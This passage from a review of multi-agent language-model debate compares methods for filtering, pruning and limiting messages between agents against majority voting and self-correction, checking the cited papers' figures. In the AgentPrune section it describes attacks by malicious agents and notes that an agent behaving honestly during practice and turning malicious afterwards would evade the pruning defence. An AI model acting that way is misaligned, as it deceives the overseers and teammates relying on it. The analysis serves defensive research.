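Jin and colleagues replace the model's confidence with a track record. Each agent stores past debates and their outcomes. When a peer sends a message, the agent looks up similar debates and calculates how often that peer's similar replies were right. It marks the message as high confidence if that rate is above 0.55 and as low confidence if it is below 0.45. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method averaged 60.7% over four tests, compared with 58.5% without the marks and 59.3% for a vote with a matched budget. The marks seem to help agents resist a wrong majority. On engineering questions where most agents started with a wrong answer, the marks cut the rate at which correct agents gave in to the majority from 41.0%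 to 25.5%. The method requires some way of knowing which past debates ended in correct answers. Jin and colleagues warn that a memory full of mistaken debates could entrench a wrong consensus.

### Keeping the messages that disagree

Nguyen and colleagues propose a filter that ignores whether a message looks right and asks whether it adds anything. Their argument starts from the effective number of agents, which redundant replies barely raise. They call the method Diversity-Aware Retention, or DAR. It works as follows:

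1. The agents answer alone.
2. The program works out the ANLL of each reply and attaches it as an uncertainty score.
3. It finds the most common answer, the "last vote", and adds this to every agent's next prompt.
4. A separate call to a language model, the filter, reads all the replies and the last vote. Its instructions are to choose the agents whose opinions "differ the most from each other and from the majority vote," and to return nothing but their numbers.
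5. The program looks up those agents' original messages and passes them on unchanged.
6. If the filter leaves nothing to pass on, the agents get all the messages, as in ordinary debate.
7. The agents revise, and after the last round the group votes.

The filter returns the numbers of the chosen messages because small models copy text poorly. When Nguyen and colleagues had it write out the messages instead, arithmetic accuracy with the smallest model fell from 74.7% to 57.0%.

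In the worked example, three agents answer A, A and B. In a full exchange, each agent has all three answers, including its own, which makes six As and three Bs in total. The filter passes on only B, so each agent that answered A has its own A and the B. The agent that answered B would learn nothing from its own message, so it falls back to the full exchange and has A, A and B. The total is now four As and three Bs, and A's share has dropped from 67% to 57%. The agents that answered A no longer see two As against one B, although they are still told that A won the last vote.

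### How much DAR gains

Nguyen and colleagues tested DAR with four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The six tasks come from the comparison by Choi and colleagues, which also included another test of common sense. In the main test, four agents exchanged messages up to twice, and the scores are averages of three runs.

For each task, the headline results use whichever of the two exchanges scored higher. A real user couldn't make that choice without knowing the answers, and the majority vote gets no such second chance. The appendix gives the scores after each exchange, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the averages over the six tasks, in per cent:

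| Model | Vote of four | Plain debate, better exchange | DAR, better exchange | DAR after one exchange | DAR after two exchanges | Vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 | 54.5 | 54.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 60.5 | 65.2 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 71.9 |

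In the headline figures, DAR beats a vote of four by 1.1 to 5.9 points. When the number of exchanges is fixed in advance, DAR with Falcon loses to the vote after one exchange and roughly ties with it after two, while DAR with Qwen2.5-3B loses after two.

The largest lead, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, may also be based on a mistake. The vote's score on the word problems, 49.4%, and its spread between runs are identical to those listed for a vote of two agents. In the tests with a sparse network, a vote of four scored 60.4% on the same problems, and the network shouldn't affect a vote. Using that figure and the appendix's higher score for common sense raises the vote's average to 52.3% and cuts DAR's reported lead from 5.9 points to 3.6.

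The last column shows a vote of eight answers, which is the natural comparison for DAR after one exchange because the four agents have by then written eight answers in total. The vote beats DAR with every model, by 1.0 to 4.2 points, and uses no peer messages or filter.

DAR looks better with eight agents, where it beats a vote of eight with all four models, by 1.7 to 2.8 points after one exchange and by 0.5 to 2.4 after two. Nguyen and colleagues don't report a vote of sixteen, which would use as many answers as DAR does after one exchange. DAR might still lead that vote with Falcon, since doubling the vote from four to eight added only 1.1 points. Its lead is less certain with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the vote was still improving quickly.

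DAR does worst with two agents, where a filter has little to choose from. Two Falcon agents averaged 64.8% with DAR, even with the better form of exchange, and 69.3% with a vote. With four Falcon agents, DAR also scored lower than the vote on predicting people's preferences (49.6% against 54.3%) and on arithmetic (96.7% against 98.3%). Nguyen and colleagues count DAR among the best methods in 42 of 48 settings, but that includes every statistical tie, and ties are likely with only three runs. In the full network, DAR had the highest average in 14 of 24 settings.

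None of the baselines is isolated self-correction, so the results can't separate the effect of better-chosen messages from that of a second attempt.

### What the filter contributes, and what it costs

Nguyen and colleagues also tested DAR with individual parts removed or replaced, using arithmetic and formal logic tasks with the two Qwen models. Averaged over the four combinations of task and model, plain debate scored 45.6% and DAR 58.5%. Removing the uncertainty scores lowered DAR's average by about one point, and removing the last vote lowered it by about two and a half. Replacing the language-model filter with a fixed rule that drops duplicate answers lowered it by about three and a half.

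One variant reverses the criterion and keeps the most similar answers. It scored 54.8%, about 70% of the way from plain debate to DAR. Keeping the most confident answers did about as well, at 54.6%. Disagreement seems to be the best of these criteria, but most of the improvement over plain debate doesn't depend on it. Shorter prompts may help small models regardless of which messages remain. A filter that dropped messages at random would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

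With the smallest model, the filter removed few of the four messages that the agents produced each round, keeping on average 3.7 on arithmetic and 3.8 on logic. Arithmetic accuracy still rose from 63.7% to 74.7%. Adding only the uncertainty scores to plain debate raised it to 69.7%, and adding only the last vote raised it to 68.0%, so the additions to the prompt probably account for much of the gain.

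The savings are also modest. At best, with Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic, DAR passed on 32% fewer messages, but the filter has to read every message before it can drop any. Four agents that each read three peers read 12 messages a round. A 32% cut leaves about 8, and the filter reads another 4, for a total of 12 again. With eight agents, the same cut would reduce 56 messages to 38, and the filter would read 8, a saving of about 18%. DAR would therefore need a fairly large group to save much reading. The filter also adds a model call, and because the agents have to wait for it, each round with four agents took 3% to 14% longer.

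### When the dissenter is wrong

Suppose three agents answer a question with two possible answers, err independently, and are each right with probability p. If they split two to one, the dissenter is right with probability 1 − p. If each agent is right 80% of the time, the dissenter is right only 20% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the dissenter is right 60% of the time. Favouring disagreement, like varying the opening answers, should therefore help where the right answer is rare and hurt where it is common. This fits DAR's loss to the vote with Falcon on arithmetic.

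The example also shows a gap in the argument for DAR. The effective-number formula assumes that replies are unbiased. A filter that selects replies for being unusual violates this assumption, because unusual replies from competent agents are more often wrong.

Real agents do not err independently, but the measured rate is similar. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, ran debates among three models from different companies on 1,754 questions. After two rounds of debate, 686 questions still had a two-to-one split, and the minority was right on 175 of them, or 25.5%. If the majority was right on all the other 511, a procedure that favours the minority would have to overturn wrong majorities 2.9 times as readily as right ones just to break even. (On some of the 511 both sides were probably wrong, so the true figure is somewhat lower.)

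Language models are bad at telling the two cases apart. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a language model read the whole debate and decided whether to overturn the majority. 42.7% of its reversals were right, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points, which works out at about 70 right reversals and 94 wrong ones. A small statistical classifier got 81.2% of its reversals right. It was trained on debates with known answers and used signs such as whether the minority had held its position and brought new arguments. DAR's filter has no such training, and its instructions don't mention the quality of a message.

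DAR is milder than overturning a vote, because agents can read the dissenting message and reject it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who began in a correct majority were still correct more than 97% of the time. If that held under DAR, passing on a wrong dissent would do little harm. But those agents could see that others agreed with them, and DAR withholds some of the agreeing answers.

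An agent that dissents because someone has misinformed it is a harder case for these filters. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), debate with one misinformed agent was never significantly better than a comparable majority vote, and on ethics questions it was worse with all three models. The misinformed agent was so influential partly because it disagreed more often than the others, so a filter that selects for disagreement would tend to pass its message on. When the misinformed agents were the majority, debate did better than the vote, and a filter like DAR ought to help in that case.

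The strongest result for showing agents a disagreement comes from a related setting, in which debaters look up facts in a shared memory. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared a memory that returns one winning fact with one that returns the conflicting facts in ranked order. Returning the ranked conflicts raised F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, by 0.34 at equal cost, and cut successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122 poisoned items. However, the researchers had planted the contradictions, so there was always a real conflict to find. In a debate, a message may differ from the others only because the agent that wrote it made a mistake.

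Nguyen and colleagues show a debate in which DAR helped turn a wrong majority answer into the right one. The question is 27 + 6 × 15 + 7 − 0 ÷ 22, which equals 124. Two agents begin with 117 and one with 124. After the first exchange, one of the agents that had answered 117 switches to 124, although its working leaves out the 27 and arrives at 97. It seems to have copied the third agent's answer without checking it, and it might just as easily have copied a wrong one.

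## Benchmark tests of limits on who speaks, to whom and when

A filter such as DAR has to read all the messages before it can drop any. A designer can avoid that step by deciding in advance which agents receive whose messages, letting only some agents speak in a round, or skipping the debate when the first answer looks sound. Some of these limits need no extra work, but others need training, extra model calls or a separate checker, and published savings don't always account for that work.

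### Links fixed in advance

Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, arranged six agents so that each heard five, four, three or two peers. They describe a network by its density, which is the number of open links divided by the number possible:

D = 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1)),

where |V| is the number of agents and |E| the number of two-way links. Six agents can have 15 links. In a ring, where each agent hears its two neighbours, only six are open, so the density is 6/15, or 2/5.

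| Task and model | Self-consistency | Full network | Ring | Input tokens saved by the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 41.5% |
| Grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 43.6% |
| Mathematics with images, GPT-4o | 53.0% | 58.2% | 59.4% | 33.1% |
| Picking the more helpful reply, Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 53.5% |
| Picking the more harmless reply, Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.7% | 61.7% | 52.2% |

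Limiting communication saves compute relative to full debate, but not relative to self-consistency. Choosing the network takes no extra compute. A ring of six agents carries 60% fewer messages than a full network of six, but total input falls by less because each agent still has to read the question and its instructions.

The GPT tests used only 100 questions each, so each score has a standard error of about four or five points. Li and colleagues made the comparison between networks more precise by starting them all from the same first answers. Even so, noise probably explains why the network with a density of 3/5 scored 63.0% on algebra, below both the ring and the next denser network, which scored 67.5%. The results are good evidence that a ring is about as accurate as a full network, but weak evidence that it is more accurate.

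To find out why hearing from fewer peers does so little damage, Li and colleagues gave one agent between two and five worked solutions and varied how many were right. Reading more solutions helped when most were right and hurt when most were wrong. The test used only three questions, but it suggests that a ring weakens the group's influence whether the group is right or wrong. An agent that hears only two peers can still conform to them if both are wrong. Sparse networks also took more rounds to reach agreement, which Li and colleagues see as allowing more discussion. In later tests by Choi and colleagues, though, longer debates mostly scored lower.

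If the agents run different models, the group's performance depends on which agent has the most links. Li and colleagues put one GPT-3.5 agent among five weaker Mistral agents and asked them to pick the more harmless reply. The group scored 67.0% when the GPT-3.5 agent was linked to all five others and 65.8% when it was linked to only one.

### Links learned from practice questions

A ring treats all links as equally useful. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Cut the Crap*, try to learn which ones to remove. They first removed 10% to 30% of the links between four GPT-3.5 agents at random, and accuracy on the broad exam MMLU rose by up to 2.83%. Their method, AgentPrune, replaces the random choice with a trained one. It covers links within a round, in which agents speak in turn and hear earlier speakers, and links that carry messages into the next round. It works as follows:

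1. Every link gets a score.
2. The program draws ten networks at random, with high-scoring links more likely to appear, and runs the agents on a practice question in each.
3. It marks the answers and raises the scores of links that appeared in successful networks.
4. A penalty keeps the table of scores simple. If all agents listen to the same two speakers, every row of the table is the same and its rank, a measure of how many distinct patterns it contains, is 1. Minimising rank directly is too hard, so the program penalises the sum of the table's singular values instead.
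5. After 5, 10 or 20 practice questions, the program cuts the 30% or 50% of links with the lowest scores and keeps the remaining network for all later questions.

Training needs questions with known answers. Running ten practice questions in ten networks each takes about as much compute as 100 full debates. If messages accounted for all the compute in a debate, cutting half the links would save half a debate per question, so the savings would offset the training after about 200 questions. If the program cut only 30% of the links, it would take about 330 questions.

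Zhang and colleagues include training when they calculate how many messages their method saves, but an algebra error makes the saving too large. Their debate has K rounds, K′ of them for training with M sampled networks, after which the program cuts a share p of the links. Subtracting the two message totals they give leaves a saving of pK − (M − 1 + p)K′ rounds' worth of messages, but they print (1 + p)K − (M + p)K′. With 20 rounds, one of them for training, ten networks and half the links cut, the correct saving is half a round's worth of messages, while the printed formula gives 19.5 rounds' worth.

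Zhang and colleagues added AgentPrune to AutoGen and GPTSwarm, two existing systems for running teams of agents, with five GPT-4 agents in each. The baseline was the same system without pruning. On MMLU, the cost of GPTSwarm fell from $47.60 to $23.05, while accuracy fell from 83.98% to 83.05%. The cost of AutoGen fell from $7.54 to $6.09, and accuracy rose from 82.13% to 82.78%. These are total costs, and Zhang and colleagues don't list the training stage separately.

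They report that pruning cut input tokens by 28.1% to 72.8%, but for grade-school word problems the percentages don't match the token counts beside them. The counts give cuts of 12.4% with AutoGen and 74.8% with GPTSwarm. At the prices that every other row implies, AutoGen's bill on these problems would have fallen from $73.21 to about $72.60, not to the printed $59.60, so either the token count or the bill must be wrong.

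Over six tests, a pruned complete network averaged 89.72% accuracy, compared with 86.55% for the unpruned complete network and 84.67% for self-consistency. The gains are hard to attribute to pruning alone because the pruned network also had links between rounds, which the unpruned one lacked.

AgentPrune's most distinctive result concerns malicious messages. Zhang and colleagues attacked agents in two ways, by altering an agent's role instructions and by interfering with the text its model generated. The first attack lowered the complete network's accuracy on MMLU from 83.1% to 78.4%. With AgentPrune, it lowered accuracy only from 84.7% to 83.9%, so pruning raised accuracy under attack by 5.5 points. AutoGen and a third system, DyLAN, gained up to 6.3 points, while GPTSwarm, which already resisted the attacks fairly well, gained little.

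This protection depends on the bad agent misbehaving during practice. An agent that answers the practice questions honestly and turns malicious afterwards keeps the links it earned, because the network does not change after practice.

### Links chosen anew each round

Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, choose the links again in every round. Their method, DySCo, scores each possible link from a sender to a receiver:

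score = αT + βc + γD + δH − ηL.

Here T is the trust the sender has earned, c is its confidence, D is how far the two agents disagree, H is how relevant the sender's role is to the receiver, and L is the number of tokens the message is expected to use. The Greek letters are weights the designer sets. Each receiver gets messages from the k senders with the highest scores. Each chosen sender writes a critique of up to 120 words for that receiver, with one reason and at most one possible error, instead of passing on its whole answer.

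After each round, DySCo updates the trust in every agent:

new T = λT + (1 − λ)(ρV + (1 − ρ)A),

where V is a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning and A measures its agreement with the majority. Suppose λ is 0.8, ρ is 0.5, and two agents both start with a trust of 0.5. One reasons well but stands nearly alone, with V = 0.9 and A = 0.2, so its trust rises to 0.51. The other reasons badly but sides with the majority, with V = 0.4 and A = 1, and its trust rises to 0.54. Unless the verifier has enough weight, the rule rewards conformity. Gou and Liu themselves warn that agents that do well early, by luck or by sounding confident, may come to dominate.

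DySCo stops a debate early once the agents agree closely enough. It weights their answers and calculates the entropy of the result, which is 0 when one answer has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. With two answers and natural logarithms, the default threshold of 0.30 means that one answer has about 91% of the weight. The debate also stops if the same answer leads for two rounds and average confidence has barely risen. Without early stopping, the agents used 25.4% more tokens on grade-school word problems and were no more accurate. Because the rule measures agreement, it can also stop a debate early when the agents settle on a wrong answer.

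Gou and Liu tested six GPT-3.5 agents for up to three rounds, on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks.

| Procedure | Word problems | Logic | Common sense | Tokens per word problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, six answers | 78.5% | 72.4% | 80.2% | 2,500 |
| Debate, full network | 82.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% | 14,800 |
| Debate, ring | 80.1% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 4,200 |
| Debate, two random peers | 80.5% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 4,200 |
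| DySCo, two chosen peers | 84.3% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 4,500 |

DySCo used about 70% fewer tokens than full debate. Having fewer links saves tokens, and so does keeping messages short; DySCo used 82.2% more tokens with full-length messages. Choosing the links doesn't save tokens, since two random peers used slightly fewer than two chosen ones, but it appears to improve accuracy, by 3.8 points on the word problems. The final vote, which gives more weight to trusted and confident agents, may account for some of that gain. The comparison with voting is also uneven, since 4,500 tokens would be enough for about eleven self-consistency answers instead of six.

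The token totals look too low and seem to leave out much of what the agents read. Six first answers use about 2,500 tokens, which leaves 2,000 for the discussion. A single round needs 12 critiques and 6 revisions, so each call would have about 110 tokens. The printed instructions for writing a critique are longer than that, even without the question and the two agents' reasoning.

Gou and Liu don't say whether they count the verifier's tokens, or what they used as the verifier in these tests. They list answer checking, running code and a separate judge model as options. If the verifier compared answers with the known solutions, DySCo's trust weights would contain information that no real user has, and the gain in accuracy would mean little.

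Gou and Liu also tested larger groups. With 12 agents, DySCo scored 86.8% on the word problems using 10,500 tokens, while full debate scored 81.8% using 58,400. They say DySCo's overhead grows linearly with the number of agents. That holds if k stays the same, but here they raised k from two peers to four as the group doubled, so the number of links quadrupled.

### One round for ten agents, with the choosing included

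The tokens used to choose which peers an agent hears can considerably change the comparison between full and limited debate. In the earlier example of ten agents with 140-token messages, we can compare one round of full debate with one round in which each agent hears two chosen peers. We assume each critique is 60 tokens long, a sender reads its own answer and the receiver's before writing a critique, and a verifier reads every agent's answer once.

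| | Everyone hears everyone | Two chosen peers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 90 | 20 |
| Tokens that receivers read | 12,600 | 1,200 |
| Tokens that senders read to write critiques | 0 | 5,600 |
| Tokens of critiques written | 0 | 1,200 |
| Tokens that the verifier reads | 0 | 1,400 |
| Total | 12,600 | 9,400 |

Choosing peers cuts the tokens that receivers read by 90%, but the saving falls to 25% when the rest of the work is counted. A ring that passes on full answers would need 2,800 tokens and no peer selection. Choosing peers saves a larger share in larger groups. Twenty agents in a full network read 53,200 tokens a round, while a network with chosen links uses 18,800, a saving of 65%.

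### Bidding for the right to speak

Fan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Communication*, limit who speaks instead of who listens. In their method, DALA, each agent drafts a message and a small neural network predicts its value to the team. The program subtracts the average predicted value of all drafts in the round, then divides the result by the standard deviation of those values and by the message's length in tokens. The agent bids this final number, called the value density, or zero if its draft is worth less than average.

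An auctioneer program then picks the set of messages with the highest total of bids that fits into the round's token budget. During training, the program subtracts from each winner's reward the harm it does to the others, which is the total of bids they could have reached without it minus the total they actually reached. This deduction follows the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule from auction theory, which is designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. Agents therefore learn to keep messages short or stay silent. Depending on the value density, an agent sends its full text, a summary, a few keywords or nothing.

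Suppose four drafts have predicted values of 8, 6, 4 and 2. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the first draft scores 1.34, the second scores 0.45, and the other two score below zero. Each bid is the score divided by the draft's length, so if the first draft is 100 tokens long and the second is 20, their bids are 0.0134 and 0.0224. Only one of them fits in a budget of 100 tokens. The second wins because its bid is higher, and it pays 0.0134, the first draft's bid.

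In this example the auction doesn't select the most valuable message, even though it would have fit within the budget. Length counts against a message twice, once in the bid and again in the budget. Comparing each draft with the average also means that if four agents each hold an equally useful fact, all of them bid zero and nobody speaks.

Fan and colleagues report that DALA scored 96.2% on grade-school word problems with 6.2 million tokens, 17% fewer than the 7.5 million AgentPrune used to score 95.8%. On MMLU, DALA scored 84.3% and AgentPrune 84.0%. They give DALA's tokens on MMLU as 380,000 in one place and 181,000 in another, so the reduction there is either 60% or 81%. They set DALA's budget by the length of the winning messages only, although the agents also write the losing drafts. Fan and colleagues don't say whether the reported totals include those drafts or the training. Training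 used either a benchmark's own training set or 2% of its questions.

The comparison has a more basic problem, because the rival methods' scores on six of the tests were almost certainly carried over from an easier setting. Fan and colleagues split the essential information in each question among the agents, so that no agent can solve it alone. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier tests, every agent saw the whole question. Yet the two papers report identical scores, to two decimal places, for all eight rival methods on the six tests they share. Those scores don't show how AgentPrune or a vote would do when the information is split.

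The tests of DALA's parts avoid this difficulty. Replacing the learned values with a crude rule, such as bidding by length, lowered accuracy on MMLU by 8.6 points and increased token use. Removing payments from the reward lowered accuracy by 6.8 points and nearly doubled token use. Within DALA, then, the bids seem to help agents decide what is worth saying.

### Hard limits on a channel

DALA uses a training method from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to act together. Gou and Liu note that researchers in that field were teaching agents whom to address, and when, before language models took part in debates. The messages in that field are usually lists of numbers, and the channel can set a hard limit on their size. For example, a message limited to eight 16-bit numbers carries at most 128 bits, so an agent with more to report has to leave something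 out.

*Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding* (2026) belongs to this line of work. In variational encoding generally, the sender's network produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number, and the receiver gets a random draw from that distribution. Training penalises messages that stand out from a fixed standard distribution. For one number, the usual penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

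A number with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 incurs no penalty, because it carries no information about what the agent has seen. One with μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25 incurs a penalty of 0.82 nats, or about 1.2 bits. Agents therefore learn to make their numbers more precise only where that improves the team's results.

Reducing channel size doesn't translate into using fewer tokens. An unsent message uses no bandwidth on a radio link, but in a debate between language models the links cost almost nothing, and the expense comes from the tokens the models read and write. By the time a draft loses DALA's auction, an agent has already used tokens to write it. Token limits are also easier to relax than channel limits, since a user with a hard question can pay for more tokens.

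### Merging messages that travel several steps

In a sparse network, a useful argument may have to pass through another agent, which can shorten it or leave it out. In *MOC*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), agents speak in turn, and each normally reads only messages from the agents directly linked to it. Multi-Order Communication (MOC) also gives each agent the original messages from agents one step further away, so it can check a paraphrase against its source.

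This gives each agent more to read, so the program merges similar messages first. It turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the most similar pairs. A smaller language model then writes five merged versions of each pair, each less than half as long as the two originals together, and the program keeps the version closest in meaning to both. Merging continues until the number of messages is within a limit, which by default is half the original number, rounded down, plus two. Ten messages become seven, while four stay as they are.

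With seven agents running Gemma-2-27B and 30% of the possible links open, Guan and colleagues' MOC raised average accuracy over six tests from 77.3% to 79.1%. The largest gain was on algebra word problems, from 69.7% to 74.4%. In the densest network, the average gain was only 0.9 points, which makes sense because agents there already receive messages directly from most of the others. Guan and colleagues always use the same network without MOC as the baseline, and they don't compare MOC with a vote.

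The savings are small and appear only in larger groups. With 20 agents, MOC reduced input from 1.338 million tokens to 1.249 million, or 6.7%. In other tests it increased input. With the much larger model DeepSeek-V3.2, agents on MMLU read 22.8% more tokens, and accuracy rose from 92.28% to 92.63%. Those scores would fit a test of 285 questions, where the gain would be one question. On networks that another program had designed for each task, input rose by 11.1% to 40.1%, not counting the merging. Merging is also slow. On one MMLU question with seven agents, it took about 80 seconds, nearly all of it spent writing the merged versions.

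Merging messages can change the balance of a debate as well as shorten it. When two agents make the same argument, merging replaces their two messages with one. This helps if the argument comes from a shared misconception, but it hides real support if the agents reached it independently.

### Debating only when the first answer looks unreliable

Unlike the methods above, which debate every question, LASE, by Yoa and colleagues, starts a debate only if the first answer looks doubtful. One agent acts as leader and answers alone. The program then checks the tokens of the final answer, without the working. It starts a debate if the least probable token falls below a threshold, or if the model's uncertainty about any token, measured as entropy, is too high. LASE therefore judges an answer by its weakest token, whereas filters such as DAR use average confidence scores, which can hide one uncertain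 digit in an otherwise fluent reply.

If the answer fails the test, one peer criticises it and the leader revises it. If the new answer also fails, another peer offers support, and the leader may then consult an expert agent. The leader hears from one peer at a time and stops as soon as its answer passes.

Yoa and colleagues prove that LASE improves on the leader's accuracy by at least

P(doubt) × ρ × δ,

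where ρ is the chance that a consulted peer has clearly found the right answer and δ is how much reading it then helps. If the leader doubts 30% of its answers, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the gain is at least 3 points. The proof also assumes that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them is right. That removes the main danger of debate by assumption.

The experiments used Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, with a vote of seven answers and a two-round debate among three agents as baselines. The results on two mathematics tests are below, with average tokens per question in brackets.

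| Test and model | One answer | Vote of seven | Debate of three | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed difficulty, Gemini | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| Hardest problems, Gemini | 55.7% (1,000) | 56.7% (7,400) | 56.0% (20,300) | 57.1% (1,800) |
| Mixed difficulty, GPT | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
| Hardest problems, GPT | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

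LASE used about 90% fewer tokens than debate and at least 75% fewer than the vote. Choosing when to debate takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities, though some commercial models don't make them available. The accuracy of LASE and the vote differed by only 0.4 to 1.9 points. Oddly, GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on the mixed set, which may be due more to how the program recognised correct answers than to the mathematics.

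The doubt test works reasonably well, but it misses many errors. When the least probable token had a probability of at least 0.99, the answer was right 85.5% of the time. When that probability was below 0.50, 50.9% of answers were right. Roughly one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and a test based on confidence accepts most of those errors without a debate.

Yoa and colleagues also ran LASE five times on the mixed problems with Gemini and took a vote over the results. This scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens per question, against 86.4% with 5,200 for the ordinary vote of seven. It is one of the few comparisons of limited communication with voting at nearly equal token use, and the difference is 8 questions out of 500. It doesn't show whether the peers were needed, because the leader gets another attempt whenever its answer looks doubtful, and Yoa and colleagues didn't test a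 leader that tried again on its own.

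## Controlled comparisons of debate with voting and working alone

The tests of DAR and LASE can't separate the effect of reading peers' messages from the effect of trying the question again. Bertalanič and Fortuna designed the experiment in *The Cost of Consensus* to separate the two. Each team consisted of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B). Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice, each time after reading the responses of all nine peers.

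Two controls keep the ten agents, the three rounds and the vote, but change what the agents read. In isolated self-correction, agents still get the extra attempts but see no messages from their peers. In the other control, they read explanations that their peers wrote for unrelated questions. This accounts for prompt length, because adding nine messages makes a prompt much longer, which alone may make a small model do worse or better. We can attribute a gain to the content of the messages only if debate beats both controls.

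GSM-Hard consists of grade-school word problems with large, awkward numbers in place of the originals. MMLU-Hard is a selection of multiple-choice questions on college physics and mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 questions from GSM-Hard, and every other pairing of model and test used 100. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated explanations | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
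|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

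Self-correction beat debate in every row, and unrelated explanations beat it in five of the six.

On GSM-Hard, Qwen scored much higher with debate than with a single answer, but agents that revised their answers alone improved slightly more. The first answers were unusually weak, perhaps because the first prompt allows at most four lines of working, a limit that the printed revision prompt lacks. At least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of questions, so a vote over them couldn't have come near 58.8%. Debate and revising alone both easily beat voting on first answers here.

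Qwen did best with the unrelated explanations, which were worked solutions to similar problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that agents may have picked up useful calculation steps from them. Even so, explanations of the actual question should have been more useful than these, but they weren't.

### Token costs and cut-off answers

Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, based on the totals in the table, which is close to the reported range of 2.1 to 3.4. Most of the extra tokens come from agents reading their peers' messages.

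The token totals seem to cover only the last round. One first answer from Ministral on GSM-Hard uses 760 tokens, so ten use 7,600. If its self-correction total of 10,707 tokens covered all three rounds, each of the 20 revisions would have used only about 155 tokens, even though a revision prompt is longer than a first prompt. Adding the first answers and a second revision round of the same size brings Qwen's totals on GSM-Hard to about 38,600 tokens per question for debate and 12,900 for self-correction. With these additions, debate uses 1.9 to 3.0 times as many tokens as self-correction across the six rows.

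This also casts doubt on the most striking result in the table, where Ministral scored 20.7% in debate and 48.3% alone. In the last round of debate on GSM-Hard, Ministral's answers averaged 338 tokens, so most of them must have hit the 350-token limit or come very close.

On MMLU-Hard, the same limit had left 82.2% of Ministral's last-round debate answers unreadable, and debate scored 26.3 points below self-correction. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3.3 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna kept the lower limit for GSM-Hard, where the program found an answer in over 99% of replies. But the program may have taken a number from an unfinished calculation as the answer, so cut-off replies could explain much of Ministral's loss.

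### Better agents, worse votes

The Qwen result on GSM-Hard is more reliable, because it comes from ten times as many questions and debate came last in all three runs. Even so, the average agent was slightly more accurate after debate (56.1%) than after self-correction (54.0%) or unrelated explanations (55.1%). Voting added only 2.7 points after debate, compared with 7.0 after self-correction and 8.1 after unrelated explanations. The same reversal happened with Llama on GSM-Hard. Its average agent was right 36.9% of the time after debate and 32.2% when working alone, but with voting, accuracy was 39.3% after debate and 41.0% when the agents worked alone.

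Debate can improve the individual agents and still give the group a worse answer. Choi and colleagues' counting model predicts this kind of loss, because reading the same messages makes agents more alike. On GSM-Hard, 83.5% of Qwen's agents gave their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after self-correction.

The rates at which agents abandoned right answers (vulnerability, v) and corrected wrong ones (recovery, r) suggest what accuracy they could have reached with more debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if both rates stay constant, the share of agents that are right approaches r / (r + v), where as many agents abandon right answers as correct wrong ones.

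| Test and model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Limit | Agents right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 56.1% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 14.4% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 59.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 59.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 43.8% |

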